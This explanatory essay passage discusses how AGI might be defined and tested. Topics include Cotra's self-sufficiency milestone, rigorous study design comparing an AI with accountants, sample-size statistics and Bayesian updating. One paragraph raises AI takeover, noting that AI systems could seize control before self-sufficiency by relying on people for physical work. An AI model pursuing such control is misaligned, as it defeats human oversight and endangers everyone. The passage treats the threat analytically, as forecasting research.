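Cotra prefers to forecast an event that would be hard to dismiss. Her milestone is "a completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that keep them running. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had proposed a similar definition of AGI in 2025.

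If every human died, the AI systems would first have to repair the power supply to keep running. They could make more copies for a while by compressing themselves into smaller models that fit on the same chips. Eventually they would need more chips, so they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto the wafers and construct buildings to house the chips. To keep growing, they would have to replace scarce materials and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks all this would require new science, and that today's systems clearly can't do it. She thinks a population of AI systems that can might exist within five years.

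She prefers this milestone to AGI partly because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. But she warns against waiting for this milestone before taking precautions, because AI systems could take control earlier and rely on people for physical work.

The milestone depends on what people choose to do with AI as well as on what AI can do. For example, people might still run a power station that an AI system could run. Cotra considers this dependence on choice an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to hand over such work within a couple of years of AI being able to do it. Someone who expects a slower handover disagrees with her about the future, and she wants a forecast to reveal that kind of disagreement.

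But the test depends on deployment, which is a drawback for deciding whether AGI exists. A system could surpass every expert at mental work and still fail because nobody had built enough robots. A population is less likely to pass without being general. Bacteria survive and copy themselves without general intelligence, and specialised machines might keep an industrial economy running for a while, but eventually a mine would run out or a machine would break in a new way, and something in the population would have to work out what to do.

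Nobody can run the full test, and Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the work and it isn't clear how replaceable the remaining people are. Companies could learn something from partial trials, such as running a power station for a year with no people on site and recording every time it needed help from outside.

### A study of one ability

A smaller question is easier to settle, such as whether a particular AI system prepares small-business tax returns better than British accountants do. Researchers testing this should publish their hypothesis, scoring rules and planned analysis before anyone takes the test, so that they don't present exploratory work, which looks for interesting patterns, as if it had confirmed a hypothesis. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that AI researchers often do this, and think vague ideas of AGI make the problem worse because they make it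 harder to tell what a study claims.

Researchers should write new tax cases after the system's training has ended and keep them secret. At least two experts should solve each case independently, and the researchers should fix or drop any case with a disputed answer before seeing the results. Otherwise, they might look for faults only in the cases the AI got wrong.

The accountants should be a random sample of those in practice, and the researchers should pay them well for correct returns. An accountant's giving up counts as a failure. The accountants and the AI get two hours per return and the same reference material and software. A separate part of the study could let the AI work without these limits.

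The AI should take the test with at least three harnesses, such as a neutral one, its developer's own and a very simple one. The researchers must choose the main one beforehand. If they used three harnesses, each with an independent 5% chance of showing a difference that didn't exist, and picked the best result afterward, the chance of a false result would rise to about 14%.

The system should also attempt every return several times. The first attempt gives the score, and the rest show how consistent the system is, which matters to clients. The researchers should state in advance how often it may make a serious mistake, such as one that exposes a client to prosecution. If the limit is 1%, the system needs to complete about 300 returns in a row without a serious mistake before we can be 95% confident that it meets the limit.

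Finally, someone with no stake in the result should run the study, check the AI's work for cheating and publish the outcome whatever it is. This rules out the AI's developer, and probably the accountants' professional association too.

### How many tasks the study needs

Suppose the AI correctly completes 63% of returns and accountants 58%. In a small study, a five-point gap could easily arise by chance. Researchers usually aim for a 5% significance level, so that the study finds a difference only one time in 20 if there is none, and 80% power, so that it detects a real five-point gap four times out of five.

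The number of independent tasks needed on each side is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.63 and p₂ = 0.58, the part in square brackets is 0.4767 and the squared gap is 0.0025, so *n* is about 1,500.

| AI's success rate | Accountants' success rate | Gap | Tasks needed on each side |
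|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 43% | 20 points | About 95 |
| 63% | 53% | 10 points | About 380 |
| 63% | 58% | 5 points | About 1,500 |
| 63% | 61% | 2 points | About 9,200 |

Detecting a gap half as large between AI and people takes roughly four times as many tasks, and many benchmarks are far too small to detect a narrow lead. ARC Prize, for example, uses 55 private ARC-AGI-3 games for commercial models. If an AI and people each attempted that many pass-or-fail tasks, the margin of error on a five-point lead would be about 18 points either way.

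Repeating tasks can't fully make up for having few of them. Suppose a system always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third and succeeds half the time on the rest, much as GPT-5 did on some of METR's tasks. Then 1,500 attempts, six at each of 250 tasks, give an estimate of its average success rate only about as precise as single attempts at 350 different tasks would.

Testing the AI and the accountant on the same tax returns can reduce the number of returns needed to compare them. If their results differ on 20% of returns, with the AI doing better on 12.5% and the accountant on 7.5%, about 630 shared returns are enough to detect the five-point gap. Sharing returns doesn't reduce the number needed if the AI's failures are unrelated to the accountant's.

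Paying accountants $100 an hour to do 1,500 two-hour returns would cost $300,000, plus the expense of writing and checking the cases. That is small compared with what companies spend on training a leading model. But the study would show only that the AI does better than the average accountant. To claim that it outperforms 90% of them, the researchers would also need many accountants and a reliable score for each. Even if every score were exact, an AI that beat 90 out of 100 randomly chosen accountants could plausibly rank between the 83rd and 94th percentiles of the profession.

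Testing for AGI would mean repeating this for every ability in the definition. Even if a system really is five points better than people on ten abilities, there is only an 11% chance that ten independent studies, each with 80% power, will all detect its lead. To raise that chance to 80%, every study would need about 3,000 tasks for the system and 3,000 for people.

### Which results should change people's minds

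A result is strong evidence if it is much more likely when one side is right than when the other is. A sceptic might think there is a 10% chance that a system can do nearly all the mental work a skilled adult can, while a believer might put the chance at 80%.

In an easy test, the system does an office job for three months while researchers check whether it learns the routine as a new employee would. Suppose a general system has a 95% chance of passing and a less general one an 80% chance. In a hard test, the system has to do eight of Marcus and Brundage's tasks. Suppose a general system has a 40% chance of passing and a less general one a 1% chance. With these invented figures, Bayes' rule gives the following new probabilities.

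| Result | Sceptic, starting at 10% | Believer, starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the easy test | 12% | 83% |
| Fails the easy test | 3% | 50% |
| Passes the hard test | 82% | 99% |
| Fails the hard test | 6% | 71% |

People who believe a system is AGI should worry most about its failures at things that ordinary people find easy. They should become much less confident if the system had good tools and a patient manager but kept making the same mistakes in its third month as in its first. Someone whose confidence rests on a benchmark should also become much less confident if the system's score fell sharply on new hidden tasks of the same kind.

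Sceptics should take most notice when a system passes a test they expected it to fail. If the panel decided the bet in Brundage's favour, Marcus would have to accept strong evidence of generality by a standard he helped write. If a system ran a business profitably for a year without anyone rescuing it, Cotra could no longer cite her vending machine example. Another high score on a mathematics test should change few minds, because both sides already expect it.

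The two sides may also disagree about the chances that go into the calculation. A sceptic might say that a narrow system has a 95% chance of passing the office test too, in which case a pass shouldn't change anyone's mind. It is better to have that argument before the test, when neither side knows which answer will help it.

### What no test can settle

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted all the results. Suppose a system passed every test of mental work but couldn't control a robot well enough to make coffee. It would fail Wozniak's test but could reach the top of DeepMind's levels, which leave out physical tasks. Another experiment wouldn't help, because both sides would already know what the system could do.

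The same problem arises when several systems share the work. If one of OpenAI's models finds a proof and another checks it, people can agree about what each did and still disagree about whether "an AGI" has to be a single model. Researchers could test the models separately and together, but the results wouldn't settle whether the term refers to a single model or to the combination.

We can't settle such questions by asking the person who coined the term, either. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that by the time ARC-AGI-3 came out, the physicist who coined it had already said that AGI was here. His opinion is good evidence of what he meant by the term in 1997. But employers, governments and other researchers don't have to use it the same way, and the OpenAI and Microsoft panel's verdict wouldn't have obliged them to either.
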